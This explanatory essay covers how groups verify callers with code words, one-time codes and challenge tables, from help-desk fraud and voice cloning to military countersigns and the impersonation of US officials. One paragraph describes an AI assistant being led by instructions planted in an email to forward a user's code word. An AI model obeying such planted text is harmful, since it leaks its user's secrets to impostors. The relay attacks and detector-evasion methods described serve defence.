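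Other help desks have let impostors in even after asking security questions. Rob Elsey, chief digital information officer of the British retailer Co-op, told the same House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that intruders had impersonated a colleague and "successfully answer[ed] a number of security questions". The help desk reset the account, and the intruders began to misuse it about an hour later. Co-op's defences detected them within minutes, but the intruders still copied members' names, addresses, contact details and dates of birth. Other organisations use details like these in their security questions, so data stolen in one breach can help an impostor answer them elsewhere.

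American hospitals had the same problem. HC3's *Social Engineering Attacks Targeting IT Help Desks in the Health Sector* (2024), an alert from the US health department's cybersecurity centre, describes callers who posed as finance staff and rang from local area codes. They knew the employee's company ID number and the last four digits of their social security number. They said their phone was broken and persuaded the help desk to register a new one for login codes. They then used that access to redirect payments to bank accounts they controlled. According to HC3, they probably collected the personal details from networking sites and earlier data breaches.

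A stranger has a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing four digits, but a caller with a stolen file can give them about as reliably as the real employee. A correct answer therefore gives the agent almost no evidence of who is calling. Payroll staff, insurers and former managers may know the details too. After a leak, the company can issue a new employee number with some trouble, but it can't change an employee's birthday.

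A company-wide code word would be a poor check, although it could at least be replaced. The chance of a leak grows with the number of people who know the word, and at a company the size of M&S, any of 50,000 people could use it to ask for the chief technology officer's password.

The word is also awkward to distribute. Every genuine caller would have to say it to an agent, who might work for an outside contractor. An impostor could call employees, pretend to be the help desk and ask them for the word. If the company posted a new word each month on its internal website, the people who most need the help desk, those who can't log in, might not be able to look it up.

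### Words for a payment team and codes for one call

A code word works better in a small group with a narrow job. The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* recommends that teams agree on verification codes for financial and other sensitive requests, use a different word for each group, and change it if anyone posts a hint online. Six people who approve payments can meet to choose a word, and they will notice when one of them leaves. The finance chief has to know the word too, or the group can't use it to detect someone impersonating him.

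IOActive's *Deepfake Defense* (2025) advises companies to avoid static phrases because they can leak. It suggests sending a short code to the person the caller claims to be, through a workplace messaging system such as Slack or Teams, and having the caller read it back. The code is new each time, so an eavesdropper can't replay it later, and a correct answer suggests that the caller can open that person's account. A payment team that already has a code word could use both checks. It would stop the payment if the caller didn't give the word, and would still confirm the request in the company's system if they did, since any of six people could have leaked it.

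A code sent through Slack has two weaknesses. An intruder who controls the finance chief's account can read it. An impostor without access to the account can try a relay, in which an accomplice calls the real finance chief, claims to be from IT and asks for the code while the impostor poses as the finance chief to the payment team. To guard against a relay, the message should state what the code is for, such as "Someone is asking us to pay HK$14 million in your name". A finance chief who reads that is much less likely to give the code to a stranger.

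Slack codes are also of little use for resetting forgotten passwords, since an employee who can't log in may not be able to open Slack. They suit payment requests better than help-desk calls.

### A second approver who checks something else

IOActive recommends at least two approvers from different parts of the company for bank transfers, new suppliers and changes to important accounts. It also suggests holding large payments and first payments to a new recipient for 2 to 24 hours, and asking for confirmation again during the hold. At Arup, a hold could have given the employee time to speak to the London office before any money left, provided the rule applied to all five accounts and nobody could waive it for an urgent order from senior management.

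A second approver adds little protection unless they judge the request independently. Suppose a fake video call would persuade one employee in five. If two people judged the request separately, it would persuade both in one case out of 25. If the second approver only asks the first, "Are you sure it was him?", the chance of persuading both stays close to one in five. If both attend the same fake meeting, they may even reassure each other. The second approver should stay off the call and contact the supposed requester by another route.

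The same problem affects a common suggestion for help desks. SiliconANGLE (2026) relays advice that two agents should sign off each reset, that the caller should appear on video without a blurred or virtual background, and that a manager should join the call or vouch for the caller. After Arup, a video appearance alone is weak evidence. A manager's word is much stronger, but only if the agent finds the manager in the company directory and places the call, because an impostor who can fake an employee may also be able to fake a manager.

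HC3 also suggests contacting the employee's supervisor, or calling the employee back on the number in the company's records. It warns that impostors may say they are too busy to take a callback. An agent can treat that as a reason to refuse the reset, although an employee whose phone really is broken can't take the call either. Some hospitals require employees to come to the help desk in person. This is hard to defeat with a cloned voice, but it doesn't work for employees who are far from an office unless a local manager can check their identity instead.

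All these checks take time, and many help desks measure agents by how quickly they finish a call. Google's guidance for company leaders, *How to stop AI voice clones from bypassing your security perimeter* (McWalters, 2026), recommends dropping that measure for any call that involves identity and rewarding agents who follow the verification rules. This may matter as much as the choice of check, because an agent whose bonus depends on short calls has a reason to skip the callback when an impatient executive objects. IOActive also wants companies to promise not to punish staff for delaying a request.

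According to McWalters, voice phishing accounted for 23% of cloud-related security incidents in Google's 2026 report on intrusions, though that figure includes callers who used their own voices. He recommends replacing text-message codes with hardware keys or passkeys, starting with executives. With these, the employee's device performs a cryptographic calculation that works only with the genuine website, so a caller has no code to ask for.

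Keys make it harder to steal a login, but an impostor can still ring the help desk and say he has lost his. If the agent registers a new key without a proper check, the keys add little protection. Google Cloud reports that the criminal group UNC3944, also called Scattered Spider, targets companies with large help desks and outsourced IT. IOActive would ban telephone resets and personal questions for administrators and people who approve payments. That seems right for a few hundred powerful accounts, but extending the ban to all 50,000 people at a retailer would leave many of them unable to work while they waited for a reset.

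### Asking the caller to whisper

Some researchers have tried to expose cloned voices without a shared secret. Software that converts a voice during a call is mostly trained on ordinary speech, so asking the caller to make an unusual sound may cause it to fail. In *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues tested 20 such tasks, including whispering, singing, clapping while speaking, and talking over music. They recorded 100 people performing them, then used the voice converter FreeVC to turn each person's recordings into imitations of the other 99. This gave them 18,600 genuine recordings and 1.6 million fakes.

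They scored the damage to each recording with the formula

M = ⅓ [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

where C is 1 if software judges that the speaker performed the task and 0 if not, W is the proportion of word information lost when software transcribes the recording, and R is an automatic rating of sound quality out of 5. A higher M means more damage. Whispered fakes averaged 53%, compared with 22% for genuine whispers. Clapping hardly separated the two groups, at 22% and 19%.

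To compare tasks, the team calculated how often the software would score a randomly chosen fake worse than a randomly chosen genuine recording. Ordinary speech gave 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, while the ten best tasks averaged 88.7%. Talking over instrumental music reached 98%, and cupping a hand over the mouth and saying foreign words each reached 97%. Coughing, putting on an accent and reading slowly were nearly useless.

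Human listeners did worse, judging 72.6% of recordings correctly on a harder set with equal numbers of fake and genuine ones. Their accuracy rose to 84.5% when they saw the software's verdict and let it decide the cases they were unsure about. The software alone was slightly more accurate, at 87.7%, but Mittal and colleagues still prefer to leave people in charge of most decisions.

Even with 84.5% accuracy, the test would cause trouble at a busy help desk. If one caller in 1,000 used a cloned voice, and the test made mistakes equally often with real and fake voices, it would wrongly flag about 180 genuine callers for every clone it caught. Asking a caller to whisper makes more sense when an agent is already suspicious, and a failed test should lead to another check instead of an accusation.

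Better software can also make these tasks obsolete. An earlier system, D-CAPTCHA, used nine of them, and Mittal and colleagues found that six no longer worked well against FreeVC. In *D-CAPTCHA++*, Nguyen-Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attacked a reconstruction of the same system by adding noise too faint for people to hear, and fooled its fake-voice detector in about 32% of attempts. Retraining the detector on such attacks cut the rate to about 2%, but an attacker can look for a different kind of noise.

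PITCH's results probably overstate how well its tasks work, because the team selected tasks that worked against FreeVC. Mittal and colleagues attribute part of that converter's weakness to a shortage of high-pitched voices in its training data, which developers can fix by collecting more recordings. The 2024 scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a converter from late 2026 would handle whispering or background music. Even a better test for synthetic speech would miss an impostor who uses his own voice to call a help desk that has never heard the real employee, because he could whisper when asked.

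## Military passwords and authentication tables

Armies routinely give the same secret to thousands of soldiers who have never met, while a company of 50,000 people would struggle to keep one code word secret. Armies must also assume that the enemy is listening and may capture someone who knows the secret or carries it on paper. US field manuals explain how the Army chooses such secrets, passes them down the ranks and replaces them.

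### The sentry's challenge and password

An American guard checks strangers with a countersign, a pair of secret words. The guard says the first word, the challenge, and the stranger must reply with the second, the password. In an example from the U.S. Army's *Guard Duty* (2017), the words are "Rainbow" and "Archer".

A guard sees a group approaching, calls "Halt!" while they are still too far away to rush him, and asks who is there. Someone answers, "Sergeant Smith, Delta Company." The guard calls Smith forward alone, stops him again once he is close enough to hear a low voice, and murmurs the challenge, "Rainbow". Smith murmurs the password, "Archer". If the guard has no other doubts, he lets Smith through, and Smith identifies the rest of his group as they pass. The others don't have to say the password, so an eavesdropper has only one chance to hear it.

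Both sides speak because Smith needs protection too, in case an enemy soldier has taken over the guard post and is collecting passwords. Smith should therefore keep quiet if he doesn't recognise the challenge. The two words must have no obvious link, since an enemy who heard the challenge "atomic" might well guess "bomb". The Army prefers words that the enemy finds hard to pronounce, so a spy who has learned the password may still give himself away when he says it.

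Inspecting officers have a third secret, the parole word. In the Army's example, an officer says "Sunshine" and the guard recites both words of the countersign, "Rainbow" and "Archer", to show that he has learned them. This test is convenient, but an enemy who discovers the parole word can use it to get the whole countersign from any guard. Since every guard knows the parole word, the enemy needs to capture only one of them.

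The U.S. Army doesn't accept a correct password as sufficient identification. A guard mustn't admit anyone who has no other identification, and he should detain anyone he reasonably doubts so that his superior can investigate. The best check in such cases is an identity card or access badge. When a guard recognises someone and knows that they may pass, he skips the countersign, according to *Using The Countersign*, a page from a military training course. This gives the enemy fewer chances to overhear the countersign.

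### How the words reach the guards

The highest headquarters in an area normally chooses the countersign, and a command uses only one at a time. If neighbouring battalions each invented their own, a patrol that strayed into the wrong sector might get shot.

Units receive the countersign from higher command in the signal operating instructions, which also list radio frequencies and call signs. According to Integrated Publishing's *Periodic Updating*, a page from an Army radio manual, the countersign changes every 24 hours, whereas the key that encrypts radio traffic can last 30 days. The difference makes sense because guards say the countersign to strangers all night, while a radio can use its key without transmitting it.

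Headquarters issues the instructions for several days at a time, in five-day packages called sets and ten-day packages called editions. Chiefs of radio teams get extracts, and *System Procedures*, part of an Army signal course, stresses that these must arrive well before anyone needs them. Patrol leaders then tell their soldiers the challenge and password in the mission briefing.

With advance delivery, Ben, the son who was abroad when his family replaced "marmalade", could leave home already knowing next month's word. But an enemy who finds a complete ten-day edition on its second day also learns the words for the next eight days, which he couldn't learn from a private who knows only that night's words. Changing the countersign every night then no longer keeps him out.

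Daily rotation matters more as the number of holders grows. Suppose, for illustration, that each holder has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the word away on any given day. In a family of four, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 0.04%. Among 10,000 soldiers, if their lapses are independent, it is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000 ≈ 63%

On those figures, somebody leaks the countersign on most days. Headquarters can't realistically prevent these leaks, but it can make sure a leaked word is useless by the following night.

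The Army's rules on countersigns let headquarters delegate its authority so that a subordinate unit can set a new countersign at once if necessary and notify headquarters immediately. This is the closest the rules come to a special drill for a word that a soldier has lost or an enemy has overheard. The guards in danger get the new word, but a patrol that left earlier will return with the old one. The guards then have to rely on faces and badges, or send someone to find the patrol.

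In wartime, a court-martial can impose a death sentence on anyone who deliberately tells the countersign or parole word to someone not entitled to it. *Countersigns and Parole Words*, a chapter of the Army's 1971 guard manual, has the same penalty and almost the same procedure, including the words "Rainbow" and "Archer". The threat probably makes soldiers more careful. It may also discourage a frightened soldier from admitting that he let the word slip, and his unit can't replace the word early unless it knows about the leak.

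Patrols ahead of friendly lines use a number combination instead of the countersign. In a common version, everyone agrees on a total, such as 11. If one soldier says "four", the other must answer "seven". An enemy who hears both numbers can work out the total, but not the countersign that would get him past the guards on the main line.

### A table for the radio

Unlike a guard, who can look at a person's face and badge, a radio operator hears only a voice, and the enemy may be listening to the exchange.

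The U.S. Army Signal School's *Communications Security (COMSEC)*, a Cold War training text, warns of "imitative deception", in which the enemy transmits messages while posing as a friendly station. If headquarters radios an order to a unit and the unit doesn't answer, an enemy operator can acknowledge the order in its place. Headquarters then thinks the unit is carrying out an order that nobody in the unit has heard.

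Operators couldn't rely on recognising each other's voices, because the Army wanted them to sound alike. *Preventive Electronic Counter-Countermeasures Techniques*, a chapter of a 1990 field manual, tells them to suppress accents and favourite phrases so that an enemy can't use these to track a unit. It also lists ten situations in which they must authenticate, or prove that they are a genuine station. Some involve suspicion, but operators must also authenticate when they order a unit to move or change where it is firing, report contact with the enemy, or come back on the air after a long silence. Authenticating in these situations can expose an impostor even when nobody is suspicious.

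If the challenge word and its reply never changed, an enemy could record them the first time anyone used them. The Army therefore gave its operators printed tables containing hundreds of challenges. In the US system called DRYAD, every unit with a radio gets the same sheet of 25 rows, labeled A to Y. Each row contains those 25 letters in its own random order.

This invented table works in the same way but has only five letters:

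| Row | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | D | A | C | E | B |
| **B** | B | E | A | C | D |
| **C** | E | C | D | B | A |
| **D** | A | D | B | E | C |
| **E** | C | B | E | A | D |

One challenge goes like this:

1. The challenger picks a row at random, in this case B.
2. He picks a letter at random from that row, in this case A.
3. He says "Authenticate Bravo Alpha" over the radio.
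4. The other operator finds row B on his own copy, moves along it to A, which is in third place, and reads the letter directly beneath. It is D, so he answers "Delta".
5. The challenger looks at the same place on his sheet and confirms the reply.

Trainees practise the same steps on a larger grid in *Authentication Table*, an exercise from an Army signal course. On that grid, the correct reply to "Charlie X-ray" is "India".

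An impostor without the small table has a one in five chance of guessing the reply. On a DRYAD sheet, any of the 25 letters could be underneath, so his chance is 1 in 25, or 4%. If the challenger asks two separate questions, the chance of guessing both is

1/25 × 1/25 = 1/625, or 0.16%

The second question uses up the sheet twice as fast. Challengers also give a second chance after a wrong reply, because a genuine operator may misread a row of tiny letters. The second try should use a new pair of letters. If the challenger accepts a correct answer to either question, a guesser's chance of passing rises to 1 − (24/25)², or about 8%.

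Even a 4% chance of letting an impostor in is high. A stranger would find it much harder to guess the countersign "Archer" from the challenge "Rainbow". But once he has overheard "Archer", he can use it until the countersign changes, whereas an overheard reply from the table answers only one challenge.

A unit under orders to listen without transmitting can't challenge the sender without revealing its position. Instead, the sender adds a pair of letters from a separate table to prove that the message is genuine. Each pair is safe to use only once, because the listener hasn't chosen a fresh challenge.

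### Overheard replies and captured sheets

The bottom row of a DRYAD sheet has nothing beneath it, but the other 24 rows provide 24 × 25 = 600 challenges. Suppose an enemy has recorded 30 of them with their replies. If the next challenge is random, he has a 5% chance of already knowing the reply. Otherwise he must guess, with slightly better odds than before because no row repeats a letter. In the small table, once he knows that "Bravo Alpha" gives "Delta", he can rule out "Delta" for every other challenge from row B. His 30 recordings raise his chance of success from 4% to about 9%.

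If challengers never repeat a challenge, an impostor can use overheard replies only to rule out letters. Choosing the same few letters from habit makes replay more likely to work.

An impostor can get past an authentication table with a relay, by putting the challenge to another genuine station and passing on its reply. Two Army rules make this harder. The station that receives a call makes the first challenge, so an impostor can't call a unit and start by challenging it. The challenger also waits no more than 15 seconds for a reply before choosing a new challenge, which leaves little time to get the answer from another station.

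Capturing a DRYAD sheet is far more useful to an enemy than listening in, because he gets all 600 answers at once. Each sheet is valid for a short period, for example six hours. If he captures the noon-to-six sheet at one o'clock, he can answer every challenge for the next five hours. Units also use the sheet to encode short numbers such as map coordinates, so he can decode any that he has recorded since noon.

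At six o'clock everyone moves to a new sheet, and the captured one becomes useless for authentication unless the enemy captured the next one too. An operator with ten days of six-hour sheets would be carrying 40 of them. Giving him fewer would limit the damage if they were captured, but someone would have to bring him new sheets more often, possibly under fire.

A unit that notices it has lost a sheet could ask everyone to change sheets early, but an enemy with the lost sheet could send the same request, correctly authenticated, to cause confusion on the radio network. Headquarters therefore needs another way to prove that the order is real, such as a messenger. Group messaging software can now cut off a lost device by giving everyone else new keys, but replacing paper sheets means delivering new ones to every remaining holder.

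### American trivia in December 1944

The best-known test of a group secret began without a printed table during the Battle of the Bulge, which started on 16 December 1944 when German forces attacked American positions in the Ardennes. Otto Skorzeny, a Waffen-SS commando, sent teams through the American lines in US uniforms to scout, cut telephone wires and pass on false orders. They had been hard to recruit because only ten of his men spoke perfect English and knew some American idioms, and another 30 to 40 spoke it well but knew no slang.

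The deception still worked in places. By Skorzeny's own account, one team persuaded an American unit to withdraw from the Belgian village of Poteau, and another switched road signs and sent a regiment the wrong way.

Three of the infiltrators were caught near Aywaille on 17 December when they couldn't give the right reply to an ordinary password. One of them, Wilhelm Schmidt, reinforced a rumour that Skorzeny planned to capture General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander. Eisenhower's staff kept him isolated over Christmas for his safety, and soldiers throughout the Ardennes became suspicious of anyone they didn't know.

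The guards began to ask strangers about state capitals, baseball and other things they thought any American would know. These questions had some advantages over a countersign. Headquarters didn't have to distribute the answers, the Germans couldn't capture a list of them, and a guard could think of a new question for each car. But nobody had made sure that the guards knew the right answers, or that genuine Americans did.

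Soldiers questioning Brigadier General Bruce Clarke held him at gunpoint for some time after he said that the Chicago Cubs, a National League team, played in the American League. Guards also repeatedly stopped General Omar Bradley, who commanded the Twelfth Army Group. Bradley later recalled that he correctly named Springfield as the capital of Illinois, but the guard insisted that it was Chicago. In some retellings, this guard briefly detained him. Another guard asked who was married to the film star Betty Grable, and let Bradley through even though he didn't know.

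One guard disputed a correct answer, and another ignored a failure to answer. Suspicion of strangers also led to worse mistakes. An American captain spent a week in detention because he was wearing German boots, and on 20 December a nervous military policeman killed two American soldiers. It isn't clear whether either soldier had failed a question.

There were few real infiltrators. By one count, 44 Germans crossed the lines in US uniforms and all but eight returned. But American firing squads shot 16 men between 23 December and 13 January after trials connected with the operation, which is hard to reconcile with only eight missing. The count may be too low, or the Americans may have blamed Skorzeny for other Germans in US clothing. Either way, Americans so outnumbered infiltrators in the area that nearly everyone who got a baseball question wrong must have been American.

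A question about baseball also tests knowledge that an impostor may have. A German who had lived in Chicago might have known the Cubs' league better than Clarke did, and an impostor on a telephone call today could look it up in seconds. The Ferrari executive's question about a book avoided both problems.

### Why a group secret can't identify an individual

A countersign has the same limit as the word Ana shares with her brother Ben. Every private in the command would answer "Archer" as Sergeant Smith does, so the password gives the guard no evidence that the man is a sergeant or that his name is Smith.

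An authentication table is more elaborate than a password, but every unit has an identical copy. If a voice on the radio claims to be divisional headquarters and correctly answers "Delta" to "Bravo Alpha", the speaker could still be a clerk in a supply company, or an enemy who has taken the clerk's sheet. An operator who follows the authentication procedure perfectly may still pass on an order from either of them to redirect artillery fire.

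Someone with the whole sheet can answer every question, so asking more won't help. Changing the sheet more often won't help either if the impostor is still on the distribution list, because a disloyal clerk will receive tomorrow's sheet along with everyone else.

To identify individuals, the Army needs something that the whole group doesn't share. A guard can compare a face with the photograph on an identity card. For messengers, the U.S. Army Signal School recommended personal acquaintance. Messengers usually travelled in pairs, a driver and a guard, and their superiors avoided sending two replacements together so that headquarters would recognise at least one. This works for a few regular messengers, but a headquarters can't know everyone who might call by radio.

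The same weakness makes it hard to find the culprit after a false order. Even with a perfect recording of the challenge and reply, investigators can't tell whose sheet the impostor used, because every holder's sheet gives the same letter.

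## How one compromised member endangers the rest: the impersonation of US officials

An enemy who captures an authentication sheet can pose as any station on the network until the sheet expires. An intruder who gets into an official's messaging account also learns who trusts that official and how to reach them. Since at least 2023, people have impersonated senior American officials and used those they deceived to find new targets. The FBI hasn't said that the impostors stole any code words, but many of their tricks would work on a group that relied on a code word.

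### From a text message to the next target

The FBI first warned the public about the impersonation campaign in May 2025 and said it had begun that April. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (FBI, 2025), a second notice published in December, dates the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors claim to be White House officials, cabinet secretaries, members of Congress or senior state officials. They contact other officials, as well as officials' relatives and acquaintances.

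Not every target gets every request, but together the two notices describe this approach:

1. The target receives a text message, or a voice message made with AI, from a supposed senior official. The impostor briefly discusses a subject the target knows well.
2. Almost immediately, he asks to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. Some impostors send a link that supposedly opens the new app but really helps them break into the target's account.
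3. On the app, he keeps the target interested. He may ask about trade negotiations, offer a meeting with the president or say that a company is considering the target for its board.
4. He asks for a passport copy, a bank transfer or an authentication code. The code lets him sync his own device with the target's contact list.
5. He may also ask the target to introduce him to someone they know.

Switching apps gives the impostor an excuse for writing from an unfamiliar account. The new app's encryption may also reassure the target, but it only stops outsiders from reading the conversation and doesn't show who is at the other end.

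An introduction can be as useful to an impersonator as a stolen contact list. Suppose a former ambassador has been messaging someone she wrongly believes is a cabinet secretary, and she tells a banker that the secretary would like to talk to him. If the banker calls her back on her usual number, she will confirm the introduction because she believes it. If they share a code word, she will give it correctly. Both checks confirm only the ambassador's identity, so the banker still has to verify the secretary's.

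In May 2025, federal authorities were investigating someone who had posed as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump’s Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles* reports that senators, governors and business leaders received texts and calls from a person who seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone. The calls came from a different number, but some people heard a voice like hers. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Wiles told associates someone had hacked her contacts. The impostor could use the stolen list to find people to call, and having it may also have made the calls more convincing, since a governor might assume that a stranger wouldn't have his private number.

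The following month, somebody opened a Signal account with the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and used AI to imitate Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The impostor contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress, according to CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*. At least two of them got voicemails, which let the impostor avoid answering questions. Reuters' *Cable reveals fake Marco Rubio with AI voice tricked global diplomats, FMs* (2025) reports that the State Department saw no direct cyber threat but warned that outsiders' data could be exposed if the impostor compromised any of the targets.

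The FBI doesn't name the impersonated officials, so it isn't certain that the Wiles and Rubio cases belong to the campaign in its notices. The same is true of a case Politico first reported in August 2026, in which Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, exchanged texts with someone posing as Wiles. An official quoted in The New York Times' *British leader exchanged texts with someone posing as Trump’s chief of staff* (2026) said that Burnham soon became suspicious and reported it, and that the messages were of no significance. AP's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) points out that Burnham had been prime minister for less than a month when the story came out. He may have had no private memory in common with Wiles to ask about, unlike the Ferrari executive, who shared one with his boss.

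Other criminals use similar impersonation to target the public. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to get money and voter data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

How far an intruder gets through contact lists depends on how many people he approaches from each account, n, and the proportion who let him into theirs, p. Each account then leads to

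R = n × p

more accounts. Suppose he writes to 100 contacts and 2% give him access. R is 2, so one account leads to two more, then four, then eight. If a prompt warning halves his success rate, R falls to 1 and each round is no larger than the last. Below 1, the chain dies out. Real contact lists overlap, so the doubling would slow down sooner or later, but a victim who quickly warns everyone they know may also protect people further along the chain.

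### How a code word would leak

The FBI suggests secret words only for families. But an official's office might give one word to everyone it deals with, so that a senator or donor could check whether a call from "the secretary" was real. An intruder could get that word in several ways.

An intruder's easiest way to learn the office's code word may be to find it in an old message. *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* (2026), a joint notice from the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describes a separate campaign in which Russian intelligence hackers got into thousands of accounts, especially on Signal. They did so without breaking the apps' encryption. One of their methods is to trick a user into linking the hacker's device to the account. On Signal this can expose the previous 45 days of messages, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Germany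 warns of state-linked phishing campaign targeting Signal users*. If anyone posted the code word in a group chat during that time, the intruder can search for it.

By June 2026 the hackers were also asking for backup recovery keys, which unlock saved copies of a user's private and group chats. FBI and CISA's *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) reproduces messages that tell the victim to create a backup and paste the key into the chat. In their earlier notice, the two agencies recommend setting sensitive messages to delete automatically. This helps protect a code word as long as nobody has copied it into their notes, but it is safer never to type the word.

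An impostor can also ask for the code word. The Russian hackers pose as the app's support staff, warn of a security problem and request a login code. One of their messages adds, "Don't tell anyone the code. Not even Signal employees." *Phishing über Messengerdienste* (2026), by Germany's domestic intelligence service (BfV) and cybersecurity authority (BSI), describes how the hackers hurry people by claiming that they will otherwise lose private data. An impostor who wants a code word could write, "We think someone has leaked the office word. Which one do you have?"

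Recorded calls are another risk, since any recording or automatic transcript will include a static code word said during the call. Leaving the word on voicemail is worse because the caller doesn't know who will listen.

Malicious software on a member's phone could capture the code word as they type it or say it nearby. The FBI and CISA warn that the Russian hackers may also start using such software. Changing the password to a messaging account wouldn't remove the software. In June 2025, Senator Ron Wyden complained to the FBI that it wasn't doing enough to recommend stronger protections already built into most phones, according to Krebs on Security.

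Finally, a member can give the code word to someone else. They may do it for money, out of resentment or under threat, but they may also mean no harm. A busy official might give it to an aide who places calls, and the aide might give it to a temporary replacement. As a result, 350 people may know the word when the office has counted only 300.

AI assistants probably make some of these leaks easier, although this is an inference and not something the FBI reports. If an assistant can read a member's email, notes and messages, an intruder who takes over the member's assistant account can use it to find a code word in seconds. An outsider might also get the assistant to forward the word by sending the member an email with instructions that the assistant mistakes for the member's own. A member who gives an assistant this access has in effect added another holder of the word. The assistant can't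 find a word that members have only memorised and said face to face.

### Five holders or 300

Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of leaking the word during a year, and one person's leak doesn't make another's more or less likely. The chance that a particular holder keeps the secret is 0.99. The chance that all N holders keep it is 0.99 multiplied by itself N times, so the chance of at least one leak is

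1 − (0.99)^N

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5% |
| 20 | 18% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A family of five will probably get through the year without a leak, but an office with 300 equally careful holders will almost certainly have at least one and should expect about three.

The 1% figure is only an illustration, and the results depend heavily on it. If the true figure were 0.1%, 300 holders would have a 26% chance of a leak. At 5%, even five holders would have a 23% chance.

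Even if the office replaces the word every month, the chance that at least one of 300 holders leaks a word during the year is still 95%. But each month's word has only about a 22% chance of leaking before the office replaces it, and an intruder who gets one can use it for a few weeks at most.

The office could instead divide its 300 contacts into 60 groups of five, each with its own word. The chance that at least one of the 60 words leaks is again 95%, but each leak would endanger five people instead of 300. But people in different groups would have no word in common.

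One leak can lead to another. Éric Bothorel, a member of the French National Assembly, received a phishing link on Signal from an acquaintance whose account hackers had already broken into, according to Meduza's *Russia’s FSB hackers launch new phishing attacks on journalists, targeting Christo Grozev* (2026). The hackers apparently chose some targets directly and found others in victims' contact lists. If the 1% is each holder's risk before anyone else has leaked, this kind of spread doesn't change the 95%, because it starts only after the first leak. But the office should expect more than three leaks.

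A shared threat changes the calculation. *FSB Hackers Impersonated Hungary's Ex-Foreign Minister to Target Kremlin Critics* (Panyi, 2026) reports that the targets included a former deputy director of Hungary's foreign intelligence service, former state secretaries and Panyi, a journalist. People like these might well belong to the same group, and one campaign could raise the risk for all of them. Suppose that each holder's risk is only 0.1% in half of all years, and that a campaign raises it to 1.9% in the other half. The average is still 1%, but 300 holders now have a 26% chance of a leak in a quiet year and a 99.7% chance in a bad one, an average of 63%. The office gets more years without a leak than it would at a steady 1%, but in a bad year it should expect nearly six leaks.

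An intruder will work harder to compromise a cabinet secretary's chief of staff than someone with few contacts. Expertise doesn't guarantee safety. The Russian hackers' victims included the head of a cybersecurity company, according to Le Monde reporting cited by Meduza.

### When the intruder also gets the next word

Rotating the code word works well after a single leak. Someone who overheard "marmalade" at a party can't use it once everyone has changed to "thimble", provided he can't guess the new word from the old one. A related word, such as "raspberry jam", would be easier to guess.

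An intruder with continuing access is much harder to get rid of. A hacker who has linked a device to someone's account can read old chats and follow new ones, according to SecurityWeek's article on the attacks in Germany. If the group announces in the chat that it has changed the code word, the hacker sees the announcement too and learns that the group suspects a leak.

| What the intruder has | What the member notices | What happens when the group changes the word |
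|---|---|---|
| The old word, overheard once | Usually nothing | The old word becomes useless |
| A device linked to the member's account | Often nothing, since the account still works | He gets the new word if anyone sends it to that account |
| Full control of the account | The member can't log in | He gets the new word if the group still trusts that account |
| The account's backup recovery key | Perhaps nothing at first | He may find the new word in a later backup, or take over the account |

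The FBI and CISA explain that a stolen backup key still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number. The victim has to generate a new key in the app's settings to stop the hacker from downloading future backups with the old one. The hacker still keeps any backups he has already copied.

The group should therefore cut off the intruder before choosing a new word. The affected member has to remove unknown devices, replace the backup key and, if the phone may contain malicious software, use a different phone. Meanwhile, the others can remove that member's account from the group chat. They should then share the new word in person or by calling numbers they already know. If the repair will take several days, the group can tell everyone to reject the old word immediately and rely on callbacks until the new one is in place.

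Changing code words also can't make the private memories in a stolen chat archive secret again, so members should be wary of verifying each other with personal questions whose answers might be in the chats.

### Noticing a leak

Some break-ins are obvious because the user can no longer log in. That user can warn the group if they have another way to reach it. The group may also spot an intruder's account among its members. The FBI and CISA advise people to check their group chats' participant lists for duplicate or fake accounts, and to verify any they find through a secure channel outside the app.

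Odd language can also give an impostor away. Christo Grozev, an investigative journalist, received a Signal message in English from a German colleague he hadn't heard from in several years, and noticed several expressions typical of Russian. The message linked to a fake Telegram login page. Some of the people who got messages from the false Wiles thought the messages didn't sound like her. But a hacker who can read someone's old messages can copy their style, and AI makes this easier.

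A leaked code word gives fewer clues, because an intruder can copy it without stopping the member from using it. The intruder also has good reason to save it for one valuable request, since every use increases the risk that two members will compare notes. Even a large campaign can go unrecognised for a long time. The FBI dated the impersonation of officials to April 2025 in its first notice, and traced it back to 2023 only in its second.

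A group is more likely to catch an impostor if its members message the supposed caller after every sensitive call. If Ruth writes to Ana, "You rang at three about the deposit," Ana can reply that she didn't. Ruth should use a different channel from the caller's, so that the impostor can't answer the message.

A group could also set a trap by posting a false word in its chat after telling every member in person to ignore it. Anyone who later says the false word on a call probably got it from the chat. A member might forget and say it by mistake, so the group should investigate the account rather than accuse the caller. The trap wouldn't catch an intruder who overheard the real word on the phone.

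### Passing the question to the real person

An impostor can sometimes pass a check without learning any secret in advance. Suppose Helen, a senator, and Marcus, who manages her office's money, share a long list of questions and answers, each used only once. An impostor calls Marcus in Helen's cloned voice and asks him to send $40,000 to a printing firm. Meanwhile, an accomplice calls Helen in Marcus's cloned voice to talk about tomorrow's meetings.

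Marcus asks, "What goes with glacier?" The impostor answers, "Sorry, you broke up for a second," and types the question to his accomplice. On the other call, the accomplice says to Helen, "Before we go on, what goes with glacier?" Helen thinks he is Marcus, is pleased that he remembered to check, and replies, "Violin." The accomplice types the word back, the impostor says it to Marcus, and Marcus sends the money.

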